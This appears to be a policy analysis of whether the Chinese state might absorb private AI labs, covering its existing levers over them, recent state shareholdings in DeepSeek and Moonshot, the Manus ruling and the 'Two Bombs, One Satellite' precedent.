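If Jamestown is right, Beijing would act before AGI arrived, and outsiders would probably see the preparations in its plans. In its brief, Jamestown expects stricter targets for computing and model capability and new national programmes, with companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance still applying the advances. It does not predict state ownership. Belief in AGI would therefore move Beijing closer to level 4 but might never lead to level 5.

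If the sceptic is right, a takeover in anticipation of AGI is unlikely. Beijing would act after a shock, such as a cyberattack or an American system whose abilities nobody could dispute. The decision could come quickly and with little warning in official plans. ChinaTalk suggested watching for a drastic centralisation of resources together with a new tone in public statements.

Singer and Sheehan argue that Chinese leaders loosen their control over technology companies when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong. If so, a growing American lead would protect the labs for a while, because Beijing would need them to catch up, and a founder like Liang would be most at risk after a great success. But the pattern is based on only a few shifts since 2017, all in the regulation of ordinary commercial technology, and it might not hold if leaders came to see AI models chiefly as weapons.

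## Control without ownership, and why it may be enough

Leaders who believed that AGI was close would still have to ask what owning the labs would add to the power they already have. The main argument against absorption is that it would add little and cost a lot. It has three premises:

- Beijing can already get what it wants from private labs.
- A takeover would make the labs worse at building models.
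- The leadership cares more about spreading AI through the economy than about reaching one breakthrough first.

A version of this argument appears in the Cairo Review under the heading "Steering Before Seizure". It depends mostly on the control Beijing already has, because a government that couldn't get what it wanted from the labs might take command of them even if that slowed research.

### What Beijing can compel without owning a lab

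Registration with the CAC, the internet regulator, is the most routine instrument. Rules from 2023 require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from providers whose services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Article 17, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI*, 2023), which in practice means chatbots and similar products for the public. By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026), up from 748 ten months earlier (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). A developer that fails the review can't legally offer its chatbot to the Chinese public, which gives the CAC strong control over how models answer political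 questions. The Carnegie Endowment reports that CAC staff also audit companies to check those answers.

The registry covers research much less well. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, examined more than 6,000 of its records, up to November 2025. Developers generally file a model family once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry and the registry doesn't record most updates. It also excludes internal company systems, military research and overseas operations. Developers must finish a model before submitting it, and the review then usually takes two to five months. A lab that trained a system close to AGI and used it only in-house would not have to file it under these rules. This gap matters because American labs already hold models back in this way.

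Party organisations operate inside the companies. The Party's constitution calls for one wherever at least three full members work, and the Company Law requires companies to support its activities. In a state-owned enterprise, the Party committee discusses and decides major issues. In a private company, it promotes Party policy and monitors compliance with the law, but has no formal power to overrule the founder. Officials can use the committee to pass on instructions and gather information, though it is an imperfect source because its members usually work for the company and may want to protect it.

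A golden share gives the state a formal seat on a company's board. The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023), a report from the Financial Times, describes one at ByteDance. In April 2021 a fund connected to the CAC and two other state groups paid 2 million yuan for 1% of the company's main Chinese unit. The stake let them nominate one of the unit's three directors, and the seat went to Wu Shugang, a Party official who had supervised online commentary at the CAC.

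Wu had a say in business strategy, investment plans and mergers, and a vote on the top three executives and their pay. The other two directors could outvote him on some issues. He had much more power over content, because the company needed his approval to appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief, who acts as chief censor. In January 2023 the CAC's fund took a 1% stake in an Alibaba subsidiary, Guangzhou Lujiao. Two people involved said the aim was tighter control over content on Alibaba's video service and web browser.

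Officials developed these rights for news and video. A director who sees investment plans might learn about a large training cluster, but he can't order a training run or reassign researchers. He may also see only what happens inside the unit. ByteDance said its unit had no ownership of, visibility into or input into the group's global operations. The national AI fund's voting stake in DeepSeek applies a similar idea to a company whose main business is training models.

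The National Intelligence Law of 2017 applies to every company, with or without a state shareholder. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work and keep its secrets, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that assistance. The Data Security Law of 2021 adds a duty to cooperate when police or state security officers collect data to protect national security or investigate crimes. Its definition of data, any record of information in electronic or other form, is broad enough to include model weights.

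Officials could probably use these laws to obtain a copy of a finished model if they knew it existed, but they would not get the team that could build the next one. The required assistance might include some technical help, but neither law puts a lab's research programme under state direction. Agencies make such demands in secret, so outsiders can't tell how broadly they have interpreted the wording.

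The state uses money and computing power mainly as inducements. Qian found that Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward for filing a model from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Several local governments offer compute vouchers, which are credits towards renting computing power. The central government has promoted data centres in poorer provinces such as Guizhou and Gansu, where land and electricity are cheap. Yu (2026), in *China’s Approach to AI*, describes the state as building a stage on which companies compete. A lab that depends on this support has a strong reason to do what officials ask.

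But not every lab depends on it. Moonshot rents the computing power it uses to train its models and prefers overseas providers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with the company said capacity in China could not replace what it rents abroad. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for large rentals of this kind. Washington may therefore be strengthening Beijing's hold on Moonshot by pushing it towards Chinese data centres.

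Local governments also fund AI companies for their own purposes. More than 30 provincial governments back their preferred companies, often against national priorities, as Lin argues in *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026). A district that pays a start-up to move there wants jobs and a famous name, and it may protect the company from demands that would drive it away.

Procurement gives the state influence as a customer. Ministries, state banks and state-owned enterprises can make a contract conditional on security checks or domestic hardware. Yu reports that procurement rules and informal guidance have been moving state-linked clouds away from Nvidia chips. This influence works poorly on developers of open-weight models, because a state body can download the model and run it without paying the lab. Many state enterprises and local governments adopted DeepSeek's models in 2025, but that alone did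 not make DeepSeek dependent on their business.

Regulators can also summon executives for a talk (约谈). Officials explain what the company has done wrong and what they expect it to change, and the executives know that fines or a ban on new downloads may follow. The method is quick and needs no court, but it can only address conduct that officials have noticed. In November 2020, soon after Jack Ma had publicly criticised China's regulators, Beijing stopped the $37 billion share sale of Ant Group, the payments company he founded, and it later fined Ant's affiliate Alibaba $2.75 billion. Both companies changed their businesses under official pressure, but the state didn't take control of either.

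More recently, in October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. A month later, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had weaker offensive cyber abilities. Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a new export registration within a week of its announcement, according to an account linked to state television cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

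The companies may have had their own reasons to weaken their models. Moonshot's new model was already beating rivals on a public index eight days after the ministry's proposal, so the proposal alone had little time to change it. American labs had also restricted their best hacking models, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said models would soon be able to do real harm. Even so, three competing companies moved in the direction Beijing wanted without first having to change owners.

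Most of these instruments are better suited to stopping or restricting what a lab does. Officials can keep a chatbot off the market, halt a share sale, or press a company to remove a dangerous ability. An order to invent something is harder to enforce from outside, because officials can't easily tell whether slow progress reflects a hard problem or a lack of effort. Existing control is probably enough if Beijing wants obedient products, but much less reliable if it wants a particular breakthrough by a particular date.

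### Why a takeover could slow research

A founder has unusual freedom to pursue a distant goal. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek repeatedly told investors in May 2026 he was still committed to AGI, Jiang reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). He put 20 billion yuan of his own money into the funding round that followed, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. A state owner could keep him as a manager, but he would lose the financial reward and the final say over which risks to take. Under state ownership, officials who answer for annual targets might not tolerate a year of failed experiments.

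Liang might also accept the trade if the state offered enough computing power. Lin reports that DeepSeek has favoured state-backed investors who can supply computing power over those who offer only money. Founders who care more about AGI than about ownership could be easier to absorb than the incentive argument implies.

Researchers have incentives of their own, especially stock options, which let them buy shares later at a price fixed today and can become very valuable if the company grows. DeepSeek had no outside valuation before 2026, which made its options hard to price. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*, a newsletter account that draws on Chinese media, argues that the company raised money mainly to solve this problem and keep its staff. A state buyer could pay out the existing options, but the staff would then have less reason to stay.

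There is little evidence on pay. The same account puts the median starting salary for algorithm jobs in China's 2026 campus recruitment at more than 24,000 yuan a month, with the best candidates getting over 50,000. These are figures for the market generally and do not compare private labs with state ones. Central state enterprises must keep their total wage bill within limits that SASAC, their state shareholder, supervises, though the rules allow exceptions for scarce specialists. A state enterprise could therefore match private salaries for a small elite team, but would find it harder to match the chance of getting rich through shares.

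Staff departures are better evidence that researchers respond to such incentives. Luo Fuli, who helped develop DeepSeek's V3, left to lead AI work at Xiaomi. Guo Daya joined ByteDance for much higher pay, and Wang Bingxuan went to Tencent, CIW reports. They left even though the authorities had reportedly told headhunters in 2025 to stop recruiting DeepSeek's staff and limited some employees' travel. None of the three moves involved a state lab, so they show that researchers will leave for a better offer, but not how many would leave because the state owned their lab.

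How many researchers would leave after a takeover also depends on how many labs the state takes. If Beijing absorbed only DeepSeek, unhappy researchers could move to ByteDance or Alibaba. If it absorbed every leading lab, they would have to go abroad, start again at a small company or leave the field, and the state could block some of those exits. The risk of losing staff is therefore a stronger argument against taking one lab than against taking all of them.

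Competition between labs quickly exposes poor methods, because customers leave when a rival's model is better or cheaper. The start-up 01.AI, for example, has turned since early 2025 to helping businesses use AI, mainly with DeepSeek's models, according to Qian. Competitors also rushed out new models after DeepSeek released R1. A state monopoly could keep using a weak method for longer, because its managers would judge progress against their own plan, with no Chinese rival to outperform them. Taking over one lab would leave most of this competitive pressure in place, but merging all seven would remove it.

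Even a monopoly could tell it was falling behind by comparing its models with American ones. But it would have fewer domestic alternatives to copy, and replacing a project director takes longer than switching to a competitor's model.

Rivalry also has drawbacks. Chinese commentators call the destructive kind neijuan, or "involution", meaning ever harder competition that leaves nobody better off. Lin describes labs that poach one another's researchers and cut prices until they make hardly any profit. Several labs also use scarce chips for similar training runs. Beijing began a campaign against involution in 2025, so its leaders evidently don't think all this competition is useful.

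Foreign customers are another reason for restraint, since state ownership would make it easy for foreign governments to justify excluding a lab. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 17.1% of global model downloads in one study that Lin cites, against 15.9% for American ones, and Z.ai sells through Amazon's cloud service, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Chinese companies already try to keep the state at a distance for this reason. DeepSeek at first refused outside money to protect its global ambitions, and ByteDance took its own name off the unit with the golden share.

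The damage might be smaller than the companies fear. Z.ai found customers on an American cloud despite being on Washington's Entity List, and developers who download a free model may not care who owns its maker. Businesses that pay for a service and send it private data would probably care more. So a takeover would hurt revenue from closed models more than it would hurt the spread of open ones.

The results of private and state developers are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. Qian found that private companies have filed most of China's generative models since 2023, while the telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom had three and five entries. Filing counts are a weak measure of quality, and there is stronger evidence in the fact that founders and private shareholders control all seven leading labs and that state enterprises with large budgets chose DeepSeek's models.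 But private labs may lead because they attracted better researchers and more risk capital from the start. Many state bodies were also building specialized models, such as Tongji University's CivilGPT for civil engineers, although state-run institutes train general models too.

A takeover would probably slow a lab down, at least for a year or two, but nobody can say by how much. This argument against a takeover also weakens as AGI approaches, which is when Beijing would have the most reason to attempt one. If AI systems did most of the research, a lab would need fewer brilliant employees and more computing power, and the state is better at supplying computing power than at keeping ambitious people happy.

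### A preference for wide use

Private competition has done much to spread AI use, as Beijing's AI+ targets call for. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model for businesses by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. By mid-2026 more than 700 million people in China used generative AI, and over 30% of larger manufacturers applied AI in some form, according to an official report summarised in UDN's *大陸生成式AI用戶破7億 普及率逾5成 從「嘗鮮」走入日常* (2026). Free models also help. The Carnegie Endowment points out that provinces could not afford to train frontier models separately but can build local applications on DeepSeek or Qwen at a fraction of the cost.

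A government with these priorities has little reason to put the labs into one secret project. Factories, hospitals and schools need different products, and many companies can try more of them than a single state lab could. The Cairo Review similarly contrasts Beijing's AI industry, which exists largely for economic growth, with an old-style weapons complex.

However, state ownership is compatible with wide use in principle. State-owned telecoms companies brought mobile internet to most of China, and a state lab could publish its weights or sell access below cost. Beijing could also take over one lab for frontier research and leave the other six to make products. A preference for wide use is therefore a strong reason not to absorb the whole industry, but a weak reason not to absorb DeepSeek alone. That reason would be weaker still if leaders decided that a single model could settle the contest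 with the United States.

### Where informal control breaks down

The argument depends on officials knowing what the labs have. A founder who made a major advance might prefer to hide it, particularly if he expected the state to seize his company because of it. The threat of absorption could therefore keep Beijing from learning what it needs to know to decide whether absorption is worthwhile. The public registry wouldn't reveal the advance, and summoning the founder wouldn't help if officials didn't know what to ask.

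Ownership is only one solution to this problem. The state could also require reports on large training runs, station inspectors in the labs, or monitor electricity and chip use at Chinese data centres. A lab that trained abroad would be harder to monitor, and the Cairo Review lists the use of offshore clusters among the conditions that might push Beijing towards tougher measures. A state owner could appoint managers with access to everything, but managers of state companies also have reasons to exaggerate success and conceal failure.

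Strict secrecy is a more serious difficulty. Chinese labs publish papers and weights, sell to foreigners and hire from one another. Researchers who move take methods with them, even if they copy no files. To keep an important advance from American intelligence, China's leaders would have to stop much of this, and the labs would then lose many of the advantages of being private.

Private companies can do secret work. American defence contractors, for example, build classified weapons with cleared staff at guarded sites. China could adopt a similar arrangement, at level 4, and leave the rest of the business alone. That might be enough for a project with a few hundred people. If an entire lab had to become secret, its private shareholders would own little more than a claim on state contracts.

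Informal control is also weaker when obedience threatens a company's survival. Beijing's campaign against involution called on companies to compete on quality instead of price. Yet in 2026 DeepSeek permanently cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75%, and Lin expected rivals to retaliate. DeepSeek's costs may have fallen enough to justify the cut, but the state's general appeal had not removed the commercial pressure to lower prices.

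A more direct conflict could arise over hardware. The Business Times reports that Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing. If Beijing ordered it to start training only in China immediately, the company might lose its place among the leading labs by complying. Its managers would have good reason to ask for exemptions, delay or look for a way around the order. A state owner could accept the loss and carry on. But Beijing could also leave Moonshot's founders in charge and compensate the company with money or, if there were enough chips, priority on domestic clusters.

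### When steering does the same damage

Steering can do some of the same harm as a takeover. The Cairo Review warns that Beijing's main risk is "gradual over-steering", in which successive controls drive away talent and discourage experiments. A founder who needs approval for his investors, chips, foreign contracts and each release may keep his shares and still lose the freedom that made his lab productive. If private labs reached that point, Beijing would already have done much of the damage a takeover would cause, so taking ownership would look less harmful.

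Investment figures do not yet show such an effect. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier, which the Carnegie Endowment attributes partly to regulatory scrutiny. In the first half of 2026, however, AI-related deals raised about 250 billion yuan, or 182% of the total for all of 2025, according to UDN. This happened despite official screening of DeepSeek's investors and Beijing's order to reverse the sale of the start-up Manus to Meta. Investors may have decided that the likely profits outweighed the interference, or that a company close to the state was a safer investment. The total also doesn't show how much of the money came from state funds.

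A clear advantage of steering over ownership is that Beijing can undo it more easily. In 2023 the CAC softened its draft rules for generative AI within three months. Officials could return a nationalized lab to private hands just as quickly on paper, but the researchers who had left would already be working elsewhere.

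## State shareholdings and blocked foreign deals since 2025

Since the start of 2025, the Chinese state has bought small stakes in leading AI companies and has made an American company give one up. The table lists the main steps in date order and assigns each a level of control. Many details come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, so the last two columns separate these from what companies, agencies and registries have made public.

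| Date | Step | Level | On the public record | From press reports or unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The NDRC, the state planning agency, orders the reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus | 1 | The order and the later split | Travel bans on two founders |
| April 2026 | Beijing plans to require approval for American investment | 1 | – | The plan itself |
| June 2026 | The national AI fund buys into DeepSeek | 2 | A valuation implied by a stock exchange filing | The fund's vote and its freedom to sell |
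| July 2026 | The same fund joins an investment in Moonshot | 2 | Another state-linked shareholder | The fund's part in the deal |
| September 2026 | The CAC, the internet regulator, investigates DeepSeek and Moonshot | 1 | – | Office visits and interviews |
| November 2026 | State-backed investors join DeepSeek's second round | 2 | The main investors and their shares | The state-backed total of 27% |

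### A new fund and a reluctant founder

The industry and finance ministries set up the national AI fund in January 2025 with a 13-year term. Almost all of its 60 billion yuan came from the third phase of the state's main chip fund, the "Big Fund", according to 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a tally of state funds' AI investments based on registry records and press reports.

DeepSeek was still refusing outside money, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was particularly wary of state-linked investors, according to unnamed Wall Street Journal sources cited in Interfax-Ukraine's *DeepSeek може випустити нову ШІ-модель у квітні, засновник не хоче продавати акції*. The state-owned Bank of China reportedly offered him a cheap loan anyway.

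### The Manus order and other limits on foreign ties

Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, sells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as web research. It is not a frontier lab. The Standard's *China blocks US$2 billion foreign acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that the agent runs on Western language models. In July 2025, after raising money from the American venture firm Benchmark, the company closed its Chinese offices and then moved to Singapore. Meta bought it in December for more than $2 billion.

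China's commerce ministry announced an investigation within days. On 27 April 2026 the NDRC said it would "prohibit foreign investment in Manus" and told the parties to withdraw the deal, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

China rarely reverses a completed deal, and it was unclear how it would enforce the order on a company in Singapore. Someone briefed on the NDRC's thinking told the Financial Times that the order was mainly a warning to others and a source of leverage before a summit between Xi and Trump (The Decoder, *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*). But by June Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus (Lee, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, 2026). On 11 August Manus announced that it would delete some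 users' data to comply with "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). The deletion covered data from 29 December, the date of Meta's purchase, onwards (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026).

The order counts as level 1 because the NDRC applied general rules on foreign investment. This rating understates the order's force because the levels measure the state's power over a lab's work, whereas here Beijing decided who could own the company. But Beijing used this power to remove a foreign owner, and both August reports describe Manus as returning to independence.

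The evidence for travel limits is weaker. Five unnamed sources told Reuters that regulators summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing in March 2026 and then barred them from leaving China. Neither man commented. The press also reported travel limits on some DeepSeek employees in 2025. A travel ban is level 2 at most, because it doesn't control what researchers work on.

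Lim (2026) reports in *Beijing blocks US$2 billion sale of Singapore-based Manus to Meta* that Beijing also planned to stop Chinese technology companies from accepting American capital without approval. If it carried out the plan, officials could veto a lab's American investors without owning a stake in it.

Such a rule would also push labs towards state money. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to figures from the data firm Zerone cited in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). If a start-up lost its American backers, few large investors without state funding would remain, apart from companies such as Tencent.

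### DeepSeek's first round

By spring 2026, DeepSeek needed both money for computing power and a valuation for its stock options. On 6 May, 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】國家大基金據報洽談領投DeepSeek首輪融資，估值或達450億美元* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the Big Fund was in talks to lead DeepSeek's first round of outside investment.

The round closed in mid-June at some 50 billion yuan, and Liang himself contributed the most, 20 billion, as Jiang reported. The Big Fund, a chip fund, did not lead the round. The state investor was the national AI fund, but almost all of that fund's money came from the Big Fund. The Big Fund had in effect invested indirectly, which may explain why early reports named it.

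Three accounts of the amount agree closely. The Wall Street Journal's sources put it at about $150 million, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek完成首輪融資 估值在中國AI新創企業中最高*. The Information, an American technology news site, reported 1 billion yuan, according to HK01's *美媒：DeepSeek完成首輪逾¥500億融資 特殊架構保梁文鋒控權*. 战投观察 tallied about 980 million yuan for 0.28% of the company.

A public filing supports that percentage. In July the luggage maker Anhui Korrun disclosed that a fund it had invested in had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek. Reuters calculated that this price values the whole company at about 351 billion yuan, in AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. At 350 billion yuan, 980 million yuan buys a 0.28% stake.

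The Information reported that only the national AI fund bought shares directly, kept its vote and could sell at any time. It said the other outside investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, where they have no votes and can't sell for five years. The Standard noted that Reuters could not immediately verify this. The claim is probably right, because the Wall Street Journal's sources also described a partnership without votes and a direct investment by the fund, but both outlets relied on unnamed sources.

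CIW concludes that companies doing business with DeepSeek now have two counterparties, Liang and Beijing. Beijing has influence over DeepSeek, but 0.28% of the votes would add very little to it without special rights like those of a golden share.

### Moonshot and Kling

The state was also buying into Moonshot. China Mobile, a central state enterprise, took part in a round of about $2 billion that valued the lab at $20 billion, according to *China's Moonshot AI Raises $2 Billion at $20 Billion Valuation*. 凤凰网's *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* (2026) reported on 9 July, based on registry data, that a social security investment fund had become a shareholder.

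Later that month Moonshot raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion. The national AI fund was reportedly one of the main investors (민, 2026, *‘키미 K3 흥행’ 중국 문샷AI, 투자금 5조원 끌어모았다*), and 战投观察 lists it as the leader of the round. Neither source gives the size of the fund's stake, but all the investors in the round together bought only about 10% of Moonshot, so the fund can't have bought more than that.

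In September the fund agreed to invest in Kling, the video-generation business of the internet company Kuaishou, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026). The tally puts that stake at about 1.14%. It also lists stakes of 0.80% in iFlytek, a language and speech technology company, and 8.95% in the security firm Chaitin. By October, only about 5.4 billion yuan of the fund's investments could be traced for the tally, less than a tenth of the total.

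The fund could not afford to buy a leading lab outright. At DeepSeek's November 2026 valuation, its entire 60 billion yuan would have bought less than 10% of the company. Half of DeepSeek would have cost more than 300 billion yuan, roughly what the Big Fund's third phase had raised for the chip industry. Beijing could find the money elsewhere, but an ordinary purchase had become much more expensive since the spring.

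### The data investigation

The CAC investigated DeepSeek and Moonshot in September 2026, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Anthropic had accused both companies of passing users' conversations to its Claude models and training on the answers. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* reported that officials visited the companies' offices and interviewed executives and staff, fearing that military, police and corporate secrets had reached the United States.

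The investigation is level 1 if the regulator was enforcing ordinary data law. It could have given Beijing a reason to put its own managers into DeepSeek, but two months later state-backed institutions joined a funding round that left Liang in charge.

### DeepSeek's second round

DeepSeek's second round raised about 105.5 billion yuan, or nearly $16 billion. A partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan holds the new investors' shares, which amount to 17.3% of DeepSeek, according to November registry records reported in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. Tencent and funds linked to the battery maker CATL each supplied about 9.6% of the partnership's capital. China Mobile and the brokerage Citic Securities supplied about 7.7% each.

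State-backed investors supplied 27% of the money in DeepSeek's second funding round, up from 2% in the first, according to details The Information obtained for *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. 聯合新聞網 relayed the percentages in *DeepSeek第二輪千億融資細節曝光！騰訊寧王領跑 吸引30家投資人入場*.

The registry partly confirms this, showing that China Mobile and Citic Securities together hold a little over 15% of the partnership. The other 12 percentage points would have to come from smaller state-backed investors, and the registered partners include China Telecom and vehicles of China Life and the investment bank CICC. The Chinese news site Guancha separately put the state's share at more than a fifth, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*.

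The percentages are also consistent with one another. If the state supplied 2% of about 51 billion yuan and 27% of 105.5 billion, its total was about 29.5 billion, or 18.8% of both rounds together, the same share as in The Information's data. The state's 2% of the first round is about 1 billion yuan, so the national AI fund alone accounts for nearly all of it.

A 27% share of the money is very different from 27% of DeepSeek, as the table shows.

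| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About 51 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Company's value afterwards | About 350 billion yuan | About 615.5 billion yuan |
| State-backed share of the money | 2% | 27% |
| Share of DeepSeek that state money bought | 0.28% | 4.7% |

The 4.7% is 27% of the 17.3% stake. New shares in the second round also diluted the national AI fund's original 0.28% to about 0.23%, so state-backed investors now own roughly 5% of DeepSeek in total. Another report, 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元* (2026), put the valuation at 607.8 billion yuan, which barely changes the result.

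The true figure could be higher, because private venture funds often raise part of their money from state bodies. But even if the state had supplied all the money in the second round, it would have bought only about 17% of DeepSeek.

### Why Liang still controls DeepSeek

Before the first funding round, Liang had an 84.29% economic interest in DeepSeek and all the votes, according to registry data in 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％*. CIW puts his control after that round at roughly 84%, but the figure dates from April. After the second round he held about 67.42% directly and indirectly, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权*. That is just above the two-thirds needed to approve a merger.

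Liang also controls shares he doesn't own. Hangzhou Chengce, a company in which he has a 99% stake, manages the partnership that holds the second-round shares. The investors get the economic benefit of those shares, but Liang decides how the partnership votes. If votes are proportional to shares, his own 67% and the partnership's 17% give him about 85% of the votes.

State investors had to accept the same terms as everyone else in the second round. Guancha reported that some refused to invest through this structure, and that those who joined could negotiate almost nothing and received little information. Beijing could presumably have demanded better terms for China Mobile, whose chairman it appoints, but it apparently didn't think a vote was worth a dispute with Liang.

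The shareholding percentages alone don't rule out a state veto, because a charter or private agreement can give a small shareholder special rights. IT之家's *DeepSeek 关联公司新增增值电信业务* reported that DeepSeek registered another change of investors and filed its charter on 24 November.

### Planned stock market listings

Several labs are preparing to sell shares to the public, which would be odd for Beijing to allow if it planned to take them over soon. DeepSeek intends to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, an exchange for technology companies. The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady* reported in October that the company would restructure first, guided by advisers including Citic Securities, which is now also a shareholder. Unnamed sources had told Reuters in July that DeepSeek aimed to file before the end of 2026.

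On 29 July, Moonshot became a joint-stock company, the legal form a mainland company needs before it lists. *月之暗面资本化进程提速* (李, 2026) reports that the registry classes it as a company in which private individuals invest or hold control. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Moonshot planned to join Z.ai and MiniMax on the Hong Kong exchange in the first quarter of 2027 and might raise up to $5 billion, 联合早报 reported in *月之暗面估值达500亿美元 拟明年初赴港上市*.

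A stock market listing makes a sudden takeover harder, because the state would have to compensate or anger many more shareholders, including ordinary savers. But a listed company can still be state-owned, as China Mobile is, and the state could gradually buy a lab's shares on the market. Chinese regulators also have to approve a mainland listing, so they could set conditions in advance.

### Whether these steps lead to ownership

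Beijing's stakes in the labs are growing, but they could keep growing without ever reaching a majority, so growth alone, the simplest reason to expect absorption, is not enough to predict it. If state-backed investors supplied 27% of every future DeepSeek round, their stake would rise towards 27% but never pass it, because other investors would supply the rest. To reach a majority, the state would have to supply more than half of the money in later rounds or buy shares from existing owners. It would also need voting rights, which most of its current holdings lack.

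The limits on foreign ties could do more to make a takeover easier. They would keep out foreign shareholders, who are among the people most likely to fight one, and travel bans would keep researchers in China. If a lab ran short of money, a rule against American capital would leave the state as one of its few possible sources of funding. The founder might then sell control to the state without being ordered to.

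For now, the same steps reduce Beijing's need to own a lab. It kept Manus out of American ownership without buying the company, and it holds a direct stake in DeepSeek that cost about 1 billion yuan. None of these measures puts officials in charge of a lab's research or computing, as level 4 or 5 would require. The October 2026 proposal to restrict exports of some AI tools could bring level 3 closer, but it concerns what labs may release abroad rather than who owns them.

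A change in the terms of state investment would be a stronger sign of absorption than another large round. Such changes could include votes for China Mobile, a board seat with power over research, or a transfer of Liang's own shares. DeepSeek's ownership has instead become more widely spread, while its founder has kept nearly all the votes.

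## The whole-nation system and the bomb and satellite precedent

Small shareholdings leave the founders in charge of their labs, whereas the state itself ran China's most celebrated technology project. From 1955 to 1970 the state directed scientists, ministries and factories to produce nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite, an effort Chinese people call "Two Bombs, One Satellite" (两弹一星). In 2023 a prominent AI scientist proposed giving AGI the same status.

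### How the state built the bombs and the satellite

The Chinese word 弹 can mean a bomb or a missile. In *Asymmetric catch-up in strategic battlefields*, Jiao and Sun (2025) count atomic and hydrogen weapons together as the first "bomb" and missiles as the second. They trace the decision to build these weapons to American nuclear threats during the Korean War.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 January 1955 | Party leaders decide to develop an atomic bomb |
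| October 1957 | The Soviet Union agrees to help with weapons |
| June 1959 | Moscow suspends that help |
| 29 June 1964 | China launches its first self-developed missile |
| 16 October 1964 | First atomic bomb test |
| 28 December 1966 | First hydrogen bomb test |
| 17 June 1967 | The test that completes the hydrogen bomb programme |
| 24 April 1970 | First satellite launch |

The hydrogen bomb dates come from *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024). Zhang points out that no other early nuclear power moved from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb as fast as China.

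China had substantial Soviet help at first. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, lists a research reactor, a particle accelerator, joint uranium mining, training and, from 1957, direct help with weapons. Jiao and Sun, who work for the Chinese Academy of Sciences and want to show the value of self-reliance, are inconsistent about this help. They quote Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the programme, as saying that Moscow supplied many key technologies, but later write that China received no core technology from abroad. The Soviet contribution was probably largest in the uranium industry and early training. Chinese scientists had to finish the weapon themselves after the last Soviet military experts left in August 1960.

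By then China was suffering a famine, and at a meeting in summer 1961 the defence industry departments proposed putting nuclear weapons on hold and working on conventional arms instead. The research departments replied that abandoning the work halfway would be the worst choice. Nie agreed with them, and Mao Zedong and Premier Zhou Enlai supported him.

In November 1962 the Party created a special commission to run the project. Zhou chaired it, and the other members were seven vice-premiers and seven ministers, so it could settle disputes between ministries immediately. According to a book extract in ThePrint, an Indian news site, Zhou managed the final months closely. General Zhang Aiping, who prepared the test, reported directly to him, and a special telephone line connected the test site to Zhou's office. In September 1964 the commission debated whether to test in October or wait until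 spring.

The state could assign scientists to the project because it employed nearly all of them, and they could rarely change jobs without permission. Many gave up research that interested them more. The theoretical physicist Zhou Guangzhao, for example, worked on the principles of China's atomic, hydrogen and neutron bombs (Wu, Wang and He, 2025, *Zhou Guangzhao and China's endeavor for nuclear weapons science and technology*). The physicist Wang Ganchang used a false name for 17 years. Ministries gave orders to the factories they owned.

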